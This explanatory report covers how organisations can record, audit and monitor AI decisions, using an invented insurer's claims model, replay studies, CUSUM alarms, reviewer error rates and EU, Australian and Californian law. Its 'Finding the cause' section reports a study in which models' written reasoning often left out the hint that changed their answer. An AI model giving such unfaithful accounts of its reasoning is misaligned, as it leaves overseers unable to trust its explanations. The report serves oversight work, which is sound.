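An office can avoid some of this variation by keeping the model's original answer and replaying only the steps around it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with QuantHarness, a system whose AI agents turn a written request into a trading strategy and try it on past market data. A reviewing agent called the Judge then recommends whether to accept the strategy.

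The researchers gave a language model three versions of the records from each of 44 runs. The first version organised the files by stage and linked them, the second held the same files without that organisation, and the third held only the final files. The model had the same number of lookups each time. It had to find specific pieces of evidence. A replay also had to reproduce the outcome of the approval step and identify the final strategy.

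| Version of the record | Evidence found | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|
| Organised files | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

An auditor can find 43% of the evidence and still complete no replays, because a replay needs several pieces together. If it needed five, and the auditor had an independent 43% chance of finding each one, the auditor would find all five about 1.5% of the time, or less than once in 44 records on average. A larger search budget might have made it possible to replay some of the unorganised records, since nothing was missing from them.

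The perfect score doesn't show that the Judge would make the same recommendation again, because the replay reran the tests on the strategy but reused the Judge's saved recommendation. At the insurer, the equivalent would be to take the model's stored answer, "gradual damage, refuse", and check that the payment software turned it into a refusal. That would reveal a fault in the payment software, but not an invoice the model had misread. The result is also limited because the 44 records cover only 30 different tasks, all from one system, and that system's developers ran the test.

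### Finding the cause

The reason given in the letter is gradual damage, but an adjuster suspects the model misread the invoice. It has the same layout as the invoices that caused the fault after the supplier's update. She could test this by running the claim twice, once with the original invoice and once with the deposit line removed, keeping everything else the same.

One run of each version isn't enough, because the answers vary. Suppose the model refuses the original claim 85% of the time and the altered one 10% of the time. The chance that a single pair of runs shows a refusal followed by a payment is 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77%. Nearly one pair in four would hide the effect or reverse it. With 20 runs of each version, she might see 17 refusals against two, which would be hard to explain by chance. She would then know that the deposit line strongly affects this model. She still couldn't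 be certain that it decided the outcome that day in February, but the general tendency is what she needs to find other affected customers.

Without February's model she can't run the test and has to rely on the reason the model gave. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an office can store that text cheaply. Anthropic tested how far to trust it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

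Both models are now old, and a quiz question with a planted hint is very different from a plumber's invoice. Still, the result means that the stored reasoning can't be treated as proof of what caused the decision. The model may have produced the letter's reason, "gradual damage", after something else had determined the outcome. The stored reasoning does record what the model wrote, and it can suggest what to test.

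When several agents share a task, investigators also have to find the one that went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers then asked language models to find both from the logs. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but it found the exact step in only 14.2% of cases. At that accuracy, an office could use such a method for little more than deciding where a person should look first, though newer models may well do better.

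Better records would make the search easier. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) link each prompt, response, model setting and tool run in one graph, so that a user can trace a bad result to its source. They designed the system around metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where an agent's decision about one layer affects the next and a single error could spread through the whole part. Their evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

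The same links also lead forwards, from a suspect invoice layout to the claims that need a lookback. But a link shows only that the model received a document. The adjuster's test with the deposit line is still needed to show that the document affected the decision.

### Whether the refusal was right

The insurer can judge the refusal without the model, but it needs evidence about the pipe and the wording of the policy on the day of the damage. By October the plumber has probably thrown the old pipe away, and the office has deleted the photographs, though the customer may still have copies on her phone.

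The office also needs a standard to judge by. In Idaho, a manager could raise a budget on appeal only if "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase. The manager relied on her own judgement, so even a perfect record of her reading would not have shown whether she applied the rule correctly. The insurer has a similar problem if its policy excludes "gradual" damage without saying whether that includes damage from a pipe that leaks for two days before splitting.

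A refusal can also be right for the wrong reason. Perhaps the pipe had leaked for months, and the model refused the claim only because it misread the deposit. The insurer then owes this customer nothing, but the same error may have led to the refusal of valid claims from other people whose invoices have that layout. If the complaints team closes the file because this refusal was correct, it will miss those claims.

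When the evidence can't be recovered, the office can stop trying to decide each case individually. The Australian government did this when it cancelled every Robodebt debt based on averaged income. For the insurer, paying £640 to a few customers who weren't entitled to it may cost less than arguing over missing photographs.

### What a decision record needs

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested whether more questions can be answered from a fuller record. His prototype chooses among possible actions by fixed rules, and stores the request, the version of each rule, the circumstances, the options and the reasons for rejecting some of them. All six of his audit questions could be answered from this record, but only two from an ordinary log of approvals and rejections. Chernov chose the questions and built the prototype, so the comparison favours his design. Because the rules are fixed, his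 system can also recalculate any decision from its record. An office can't expect this from a language model's judgement.

Khatchadourian, Mao and colleagues, and Souza and colleagues also tested their own software. None of these studies measured whether better records help an outsider resolve a real complaint. But they show what goes wrong when particular fields are missing, and together with the court cases they suggest that records should contain the following.

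| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Form, photographs and other inputs, exactly as received | Establishing what the model saw, and changing one detail to test a cause |
| Source of each input, such as a customer's answer or a clerk's observation | Disputing a wrong fact |
| Model, version, supplier and the settings actually sent | Repeating the decision, or knowing that nobody can |
| Instructions, and the version of the policy in force | Repeating the decision and judging whether it was justified |
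| Each tool call with its request, result, errors and retries | Replaying with the original answers and tracing an error to its source |
| Any stored memory the agent could use | Finding influences from earlier cases |
| The model's raw answer, and how other software read it | Telling the model's decision from a default or a processing error |
| Options the system rejected, and the rules that excluded them | Seeing whether a better option was available |
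| What each person opened, changed and approved | Finding out whether the human check took place |
| Approvals for new versions and new uses | Comparing the system's work with its original purpose |
| One case number and time stamp across all suppliers | Joining the pieces and finding similar cases |
| Appeals, inspections and later outcomes | Judging whether the decision was right |

The human fields are easy to neglect because engineers design most logs for their own use. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to include approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them, alongside technical changes. They also want it to be tamper-evident, so that altering an entry leaves a trace. Khatchadourian's rewritten logs are a good argument for this, although a flaw in the test software caused the rewriting and nobody was trying to hide anything.

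Storing the records of single claims is cheap. If the photographs and documents for one claim take up 10 megabytes, the office adds 30 gigabytes a day, or about 11 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of £20 per terabyte a month, keeping a full year's records would cost about £220 a month, roughly a day's pay for an adjuster at £30 an hour. Agents that work on one case for weeks produce far more text, and designing the links between files that QuantHarness needed for its replays will probably cost more than the disks.

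The records also create a privacy risk. The file on the burst pipe contains pictures of the inside of a customer's home, her bank details and perhaps a remark about her health. A more complete record exposes more to a thief or a curious employee. The insurer can store this personal information separately from the technical log and let only investigators open it. In the Idaho case, Winmill suggested similar limits for the copyrighted booklet, with a court order to protect it and access only to the pages that a dispute required.

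Customers may also ask the insurer to delete their data. Ding and colleagues note that a deleted item can survive in summaries or other copies made from it, so the office has to know where every copy is. After deleting a photograph, the office could keep its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. Khatchadourian notes that hashes can be used to detect a change but not to identify what changed. The office could still use the hash in October to confirm that the picture on the customer's phone is the same file she sent in February.

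A good record can also be used against the organisation that keeps it, so managers have a reason to store less. Idaho's programme manager testified that the department had always meant to test its budget tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. Judge Winmill counted the lack of testing against the department. Missing evidence also hurt the employer in the air traffic controllers' case, where the drug tests were the only evidence of drug use and nobody could repeat them.

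## What organisations check and record, and what the law requires

Managers who fear what their records might reveal have a reason to keep few of them, but only surveys can show how many organisations check their AI systems. Most of these surveys are weak. The best is the American Hospital Association's, which invites every US hospital to answer the same questions. Researchers publish its wording and response rate.

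### Hospitals and their predictive models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2024 round of a hospital survey for the US government. The survey drew answers from 2,253 hospitals, a response rate of 51%. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, meaning models that score a patient's risk or forecast events such as missed appointments. It asked the 1,587 hospitals that used these models what share of them they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or hospital group.

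| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did nothing to check their models after launch, but at nearly one in five, the person answering didn't know. The questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. Others may still have been monitoring the models, because 66% of hospitals made a special AI committee accountable for evaluation and only 41% named IT staff. But if the head of IT doesn't know whether anyone checks the models, a doctor who notices strange scores may not know whom to tell either.

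The question also didn't define "monitoring" and grouped it with a single evaluation in the same answer. A hospital that tested its sepsis model once, a month after launch, could truthfully give the same answer as one whose staff compare alerts with diagnoses every week. The question also didn't cover whether anyone could switch off a model that failed. The share of hospitals with a verification pathway is therefore probably lower than 58%.

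Independent hospitals used predictive AI less often than hospitals in a group (37% against 86%), and those that used it checked it less. Among users, 62% of group hospitals monitored all or most of their models after launch, compared with 38% of independent ones. The gap in accuracy checks widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share of group hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 66% to 76%. The share of independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, a change small enough to be chance. A group can have a central team test a model once, while a small hospital has to find its own statistician. Tests of Epic's sepsis model showed that a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

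Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed the same survey and got 58.1% for monitoring after launch. This confirms the calculation but adds no independent evidence. They also found that the hospitals that didn't reply were more often small, rural and outside a group. To compensate, both teams gave extra weight to replies from hospitals like these. But weighting can correct only for traits that researchers can measure. It would not correct for the possibility that a hospital with a well-run IT department may be more likely to return a questionnaire about IT.

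Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The survey changed its opening question between the two years, which may explain part of the rise. Still, a hospital that can't name a model's developer is unlikely to hear when that developer changes the model.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey round used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The round had a response rate of 55%. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to an appointment and writes the clinical note. A third used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. The 2024 question on monitoring covered only predictive models, so its answers don't apply to these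 tools. An invented symptom in a note could pass into later decisions as a fact, much as a wrong figure did in Laban and colleagues' document experiment.

### Why willing organisations struggle to monitor

The hospital figures don't show what stops the others, but Rao and colleagues offer some explanations in their March 2026 report for NIST. At three workshops in April and May 2025, they collected comments from about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted these comments, along with excerpts from 87 papers, into gaps, barriers and open questions.

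Some participants complained repeatedly that they lacked ground truth, meaning good data to check answers against. Others asked whether anyone had measured the system's performance at the start, since drift is hard to recognise without a baseline. One asked how to tell that a model had become stale. Even with a baseline, an organisation has to decide how large a change should trigger a review, and the participants had no agreed thresholds.

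Scattered logs were another barrier, and they would also delay the insurer's reconstruction of a claim. Logs are hardest to combine in systems with several agents, because messages take time to travel and no single snapshot can capture what every agent was doing at one moment. The organisation has no log of some work. Participants described employees who had an approved AI tool but used a personal account for some of their questions.

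Several participants thought money and competition worked against monitoring. A supplier won't build it unless customers will pay for it, and a company gains little by reporting its own incidents. Careful organisations also face obstacles. One participant complained that even field studies exempt from the rules on human subjects could wait months for approval. Others doubted whether outsiders could trust a company's monitoring of its own compliance.

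Asking users for feedback doesn't solve the problem. A participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The insurer's appeals have the same bias.

The workshops also did not settle who should monitor a system and who should repair it. In the hospital survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each check the others' work. But when groups share responsibility, each can also rely on another, as DEWR's lawyers and policy staff did in Australia.

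None of this measures how common the problems are. NIST invited outside experts to the smaller workshop who already knew about monitoring, and they probably had more experience of its difficulties than people at an average company. The comments come from notes rather than recordings, and a problem ten people mention isn't necessarily ten times as common as one a single person mentions. The report is more useful as a list of things an organisation should check for itself.

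### Financial firms and teams that build agents

In 2024, 118 firms took part in a survey of AI by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms. Of these, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators linked the partial understanding mainly to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for about a third of all uses.

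Firms rated themselves, so their answers can't show whether they were overconfident. A firm that has never tried to explain a refused loan may be more confident that it understands its model than a firm that has tried, even if the second firm checks its decisions more carefully.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more reassuring picture of AI agents. The researchers surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployed agents in depth. They found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a hundred steps. A person who checks the work at least every ten steps also has a better chance of catching an error before the agent builds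 on it.

These practitioners were not randomly sampled from companies with agents, and the most careless teams may have been the least likely to take part. Human evaluation can also mean that a developer reads sample answers before launch, which doesn't check the decisions the agent makes afterwards. The data are from 2025, when most agents couldn't manage long tasks reliably, and companies may give newer agents more autonomy.

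### Do companies still want people to approve changes?

Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat appear to show that companies have become more cautious about letting AI agents change live software, such as the program that pays an insurer's claims. In July, 75% of respondents let agents make some of these changes after automated tests, without human approval, or were preparing to do so within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In August the figure was 56%.

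Both percentages exclude companies that don't use autonomous agents, and both combine current practice with plans. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards allowing them. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked for companies with autonomous agents. The July and August respondents were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer, so the 19-point fall could reflect differences between the groups, which a margin of error doesn't cover. If the samples were random, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and chance would be unlikely to explain the fall, provided that July's group was about as large.

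The difference between the July and August respondents doesn't explain the fall. People with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In July, 88% of these buyers were willing to go without approval, a higher share than among the other respondents. If nobody's views had changed, the larger share of buyers would have raised the overall figure to about 77% in August. Among buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

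The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Large companies seldom adopt new testing tools that fast, so the August survey probably reached different kinds of companies, which casts more doubt on the comparison.

The earlier figures don't form a steady trend either. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers 157 companies, two-thirds of which allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. This is apparently the June survey that Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* describes. If so, the share went from about 67% to 75% and then to 56%. The August figure would be 47% if it included companies without autonomous agents, as the June figure may have done. Establishing a trend would require several more survey rounds with the same companies.

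In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies tested AI before launch said that an agent or feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. In the June survey, half said so. Okoone reports that the most common reason for distrusting automated tests, given by 29%, was that they didn't reflect real outcomes. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of companies that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled from one in twenty between June and July, while the failure rate stayed about the same. Trust may have grown without better results, but changes in the survey samples could also explain the pattern.

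All these failures were visible to customers. A company whose agent had been quietly refusing valid claims for months would have answered "no".

#### Surveys by companies that sell monitoring

Many other surveys come from companies that sell monitoring software, and they deserve less weight than VentureBeat's, let alone the hospital survey. These companies profit when a survey finds that monitoring is poor. Without lying, they can word the questions so broadly that any odd chatbot answer counts as an "AI incident", and they can publish only the most alarming results.

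Who replies to a survey can distort the result even if every question is fair. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies had a serious AI failure last year, and a seller of monitoring tools sends all 1,000 a questionnaire. Companies that had a failure are more interested in the subject, so 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The seller receives 60 replies from companies with a failure and 80 from companies without one, and reports that 43% of companies had a serious failure, when the true figure is 20%.

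A larger mailing would reduce the margin of error but leave the result just as wrong. The seller could correct it only by persuading more of the non-respondents to reply, or by finding out how they differ from the companies that did. Few sellers publish enough detail for a reader to judge whether they tried.

### What EU law requires

The law may require checks that organisations don't carry out voluntarily. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring for individuals and decisions about public benefits.

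Article 12 of the Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs have to help people recognise risks, follow the system's performance after it goes on sale and monitor its daily operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record. A log could therefore comply and still omit much of what an office needs to reconstruct a decision, such as the photographs given to the model.

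Articles 19 and 26 require the company that supplies the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless another law, particularly one on data protection, provides otherwise.

The monitoring duties are also split between the two. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Under Article 26, the deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents. These duties could close the gap between a supplier that never sees a customer's refused claims and an office that doesn't know the model has changed. But if the instructions tell the deployer to watch only for error messages, a failure that produces none can continue.

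Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most kinds of listed system. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

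Even then, many of the systems in earlier cases would fall outside them. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, but not household claims, so if the invented insurer sold policies in Ireland, the Act's logging duties would probably not apply to its claims model. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging formula and the Australian penalty software would probably not count as AI, although they produced wrong decisions for years.

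#### An explanation a customer can use

EU data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation, whether or not the system counts as high-risk. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the check worked.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the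 company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. In Idaho, care recipients had to sue to see the formula behind their budgets.

The court's suggestion resembles the adjuster's test with the deposit line. An insurer that has kept neither the original inputs nor the model may therefore be unable to give a customer an explanation they are legally entitled to.

This right applies to decisions a computer makes alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can't necessarily avoid it by adding a clerk at the end of the process. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

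### Australia, California and American banks

Australia's duty is much lighter. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies, stating the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information used. The duty applies to decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make them or to do something substantially and directly related to making them.

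The law covers systems with fixed rules, which the EU's Act leaves out, because it refers to computer programs. But it requires only general categories of information. Centrelink could have complied during Robodebt by stating that a program used tax data to calculate overpayments, without disclosing that the program divided a year's income by 26. The new duty doesn't require an agency to check the calculation, log it or explain it to the person who receives the letter.

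Since 1 October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, and data used to develop or adapt it for a particular employer. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

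That would help a person in Derek Mobley's position, who suspects a screening tool only after many rejections. Four years of inputs and results would also let an expert look for a pattern across applicants, which can't be seen in a single rejection letter. But keeping the records for four years won't make them complete if the tool never stored which version of the model produced each score.

American banks have the longest experience with duties to check models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance in which they told banks to monitor their models in use, compare predictions with outcomes and have independent people challenge the models. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with guidance that keeps the monitoring and the comparison with outcomes but does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

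A bank that compares predictions with outcomes still learns nothing about the applicants it refused. Banks using generative AI must still follow other laws and meet their general duty to manage risk, but the exclusion of generative AI leaves them without specific instructions for the systems whose decisions are hardest to reproduce.

### Six months of logs and years of errors

Whether six months of logs is enough depends on how long it takes to discover a fault. The table applies the EU's six-month minimum and California's four years to faults from the earlier cases. It assumes that decisions were spread evenly over time and that the organisation deleted each record as soon as the law allowed. Each percentage is the share of decisions made between the start of the fault and its discovery that would still be on file.

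| Fault | Time to discovery | On file with six months' retention | On file with four years' retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian framework, fourth software error | 5 years 10 months | 9% | 69% |
| Robodebt, income averaging | Nearly 5 years | 10% | 83% |
| MiDAS, automatic fraud findings | 22 months | 27% | 100% |
| Australian framework, unlawful cancellations | 17 months | 35% | 100% |
| HMRC, child benefit | A few months | Probably 100% | 100% |
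| Claude, misrouted requests | 3 to 4 weeks | 100% | 100% |

These are not the agencies' real retention periods, and neither law would have covered most of the cases. The government faults also became public through inquiries, so they probably lasted longer than most. But the table shows that the six-month minimum is long enough when users can see that an answer is wrong and complain within weeks. It is too short when the people affected don't know that a decision was wrong, and they most need the organisation to find them from its own records.

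Six months of records would have been just enough for the invented insurer, which found its fault on day 180. But an office that kept records only for the minimum period could have deleted the file of the customer with the burst pipe in August, two months before she complained.

Storage is cheap, but privacy is a good reason to limit how long an organisation keeps records. European data protection law forbids it to keep personal data for longer than it needs them. An insurer could reasonably argue that it needs the evidence for a decision for as long as the customer can challenge that decision, which in many places is years.

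## Checks that shorten the time to discovery

To discover problems sooner, an insurer has to examine decisions while they are recent. The simplest way is to investigate a random sample of them each day. Keeping records for longer only helps the insurer repair the damage after a late discovery.

### How many decisions to review

If 2% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 150 contains at least one wrong decision is

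1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The claims office needs to know whether errors have become more frequent, but one error doesn't prove that they have. Even at the normal error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 150 would contain at least one error about half the time.

Suppose adjusters review 50 random claims a day. On average, they should find one error every four days before the supplier's update and one a day after it. A single day's sample can't show whether the error rate has changed, because 22% of daily samples contain at least one error before the update and 36% contain none after it.

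A manager who runs a fresh statistical test each morning, with a 5% false alarm rate, can expect a false alarm about every 20 days. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found in experiments that naive repeated testing of a model's accuracy also gave far too many false alarms, while methods based on a running total kept the rate close to the intended 5%.

### A running total that raises an alarm

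A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running total. In the basic form that *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes, each new measurement adds its distance above the normal level, minus a small allowance. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold.

For counts of errors, the office can score each reviewed claim by how much better the result fits the bad error rate (2%) than the normal one (0.5%):

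wrong decision: ln(0.02 / 0.005) = +1.386

correct decision: ln(0.98 / 0.995) = −0.015

These scores are log-likelihood ratios. Each evening the office adds the day's 50 scores to the total, replaces a negative total with zero, and raises the alarm if the total has reached 5.5. Here is one possible run after the update:

| Day | Errors in 50 reviews | Day's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
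| 1 | 1 | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.76 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +2.04 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.64 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.76 | 1.93 |
| 6 | 2 | +2.04 | 3.97 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.64 | 4.61 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.76 | 3.85 |
| 9 | 2 | +2.04 | 5.90 (alarm) |

With one error a day, the total rises by an average of 0.64 a day, so it reaches 5.5 in roughly nine days, compared with the 150 days the office in the example took.

False alarms are rare. While the error rate is normal, the chance that the total climbs from zero to 5.5 before it returns to zero is at most e⁻⁵·⁵, or about 1 in 245. Each attempt takes at least a day, so false alarms come at least 245 days apart on average. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) notes that the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the guaranteed gap between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would add about three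 days to detection and put false alarms at least five years apart on average.

These figures hold only if the office draws claims at random, knows its normal error rate, and updates the total once a day. They also depend on the error rate jumping to 2% at once and staying there, with errors independent of each other, and on reviewers finding every error the same day and never marking a correct decision as wrong. If an inspection takes a week, the alarm comes a week later.

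The assumption that reviewers catch every error is the least realistic. If they catch only 60%, they find 0.15 errors a day before the update and 0.6 after it. An alarm set for those rates takes about 14 days to detect the change. An office that keeps the old settings because it wrongly believes its reviewers catch everything would wait roughly a month. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, 2022) describes the same weakness in charts that monitor surgery, where a wrong guess about the size of the change can cause both false alerts and long delays.

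Tests on real monitoring tasks show the trade-off too. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing models that predict disease, went through 48 test runs, each with an artificial shift. Doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 but raised the number of missed shifts from 7 to 10.

Random review is least effective at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, 50 reviews a day will include an affected claim about once every 200 days. An office that can guess where errors would do most harm can review more claims of that kind. If all 45 additional daily errors were refusals, about one refusal in nine would now be wrong because of the update. Reviewing 25 refusals a day would find nearly three of these errors, and the other 25 reviews could cover payments.

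### What reviewers overlook

A 60% catch rate for trained staff is higher than experiments often find. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted writing, 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors.

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the written rules for what counted, although the rules were on the same screen. Each participant saw only ten tables, so the 31% may depend heavily on one difficult table. Still, an adjuster reviewing the insurer's claims faces the harder kind of error,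 because the deposit is on the invoice but the model misinterpreted it.

People also tend to defer to automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these percentages can't be carried over to ordinary practice.

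Early impressions don't always have this effect. When Beck and colleagues made the first three AI answers either all right or all wrong, people checked the next seven about equally well. Longer exposure may matter more. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for letters while a mock model drew boxes to mark them. As the model became more accurate, people were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

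Paying people for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for finishing in the top 10%, and it had no consistent effect, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Even a small amount of extra work did change behaviour, as participants rejected fewer figures if they had to type in the right one each time. An insurer that makes its adjusters write a report on every error they find should therefore expect them to find fewer.

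Reviewers also don't always correct the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected between 29% and 55% of the wrong ratings, depending on how far off they were. They often expressed disagreement with a wrong rating but left their own rating unchanged. In an insurer's review, an adjuster's doubts would therefore have to count as a result even if she doesn't reverse the decision.

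#### Rare errors and planted test cases

An adjuster who finds one error every four days spends most of her time confirming correct decisions. Experiments on visual search suggest that this alone makes her more likely to miss the next error. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them apart from other items about as well, but they were much more willing to answer that no target was there. In some experiments, making targets rarer was enough to raise the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

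The average effect is probably somewhat too large, since smaller studies reported bigger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. The studies also had people look for letters, weapons or tumours in pictures, which isn't quite the same as reading an insurance file. On the other hand, targets in most studies appeared in 2% to 5% of pictures, far more often than errors did in the insurer's sample.

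Few remedies for missing rare targets have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one research group, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed planted targets with real ones and told people afterwards where each planted target had been. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, without a significant rise in false alarms. Airports already use a similar method, projecting images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

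But the benefit covered only the kinds of target the researchers had planted. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was the same kind, they got no better at finding the other. An insurer that plants only claims with miscalculated totals shouldn't expect its adjusters to get better at spotting misread deposits.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every picture whether they were right strengthened the bias, perhaps because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The insurer could avoid this by giving immediate feedback only on planted claims.

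Planted claims also measure the catch rate that the running-total alarm needs. If adjusters find 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. Planting 100 claims at five a day takes 20 working days and adds a tenth to the adjusters' work. The office has to leave these claims out of the running total and make sure nobody pays them.

### Deciding some claims twice

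The insurer can avoid much of this bias by hiding the model's answer. An adjuster decides the claim from the form, photographs and invoice, and the office then compares her decision with the model's. She has no model answer to defer to, and she can't drift into answering "no error" because she has to decide every claim herself.

If deciding a claim takes ten minutes and checking one takes nine, deciding adds only a minute per claim. But the office now has to account for adjusters' mistakes. If adjusters get 1% of claims wrong and the model 0.5%, the two will disagree on about 1.5% of claims, or 0.75 a day in a sample of 50. When the update quadruples the model's error rate to 2%, disagreements only double, to about 3% of claims, or 1.5 a day. A second adjuster therefore has to settle each disagreement, which adds one or two reviews a day.

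Double decisions also miss any mistake that the adjuster and the model share. If the company's guidance wrongly treats a deposit as full payment, both will refuse the claim and the office will record that they agreed.

When a refusal prevents anyone from seeing the outcome, as in lending, a second opinion shows only what another person would have decided. A lender can learn more by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse, though it has to accept some defaults and wait to see whether the loans are repaid. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) also shows that a CUSUM alarm on a medical model may sound too often or too rarely if it doesn't account for how doctors' responses to the model change what happens to patients.

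### A second model as reviewer

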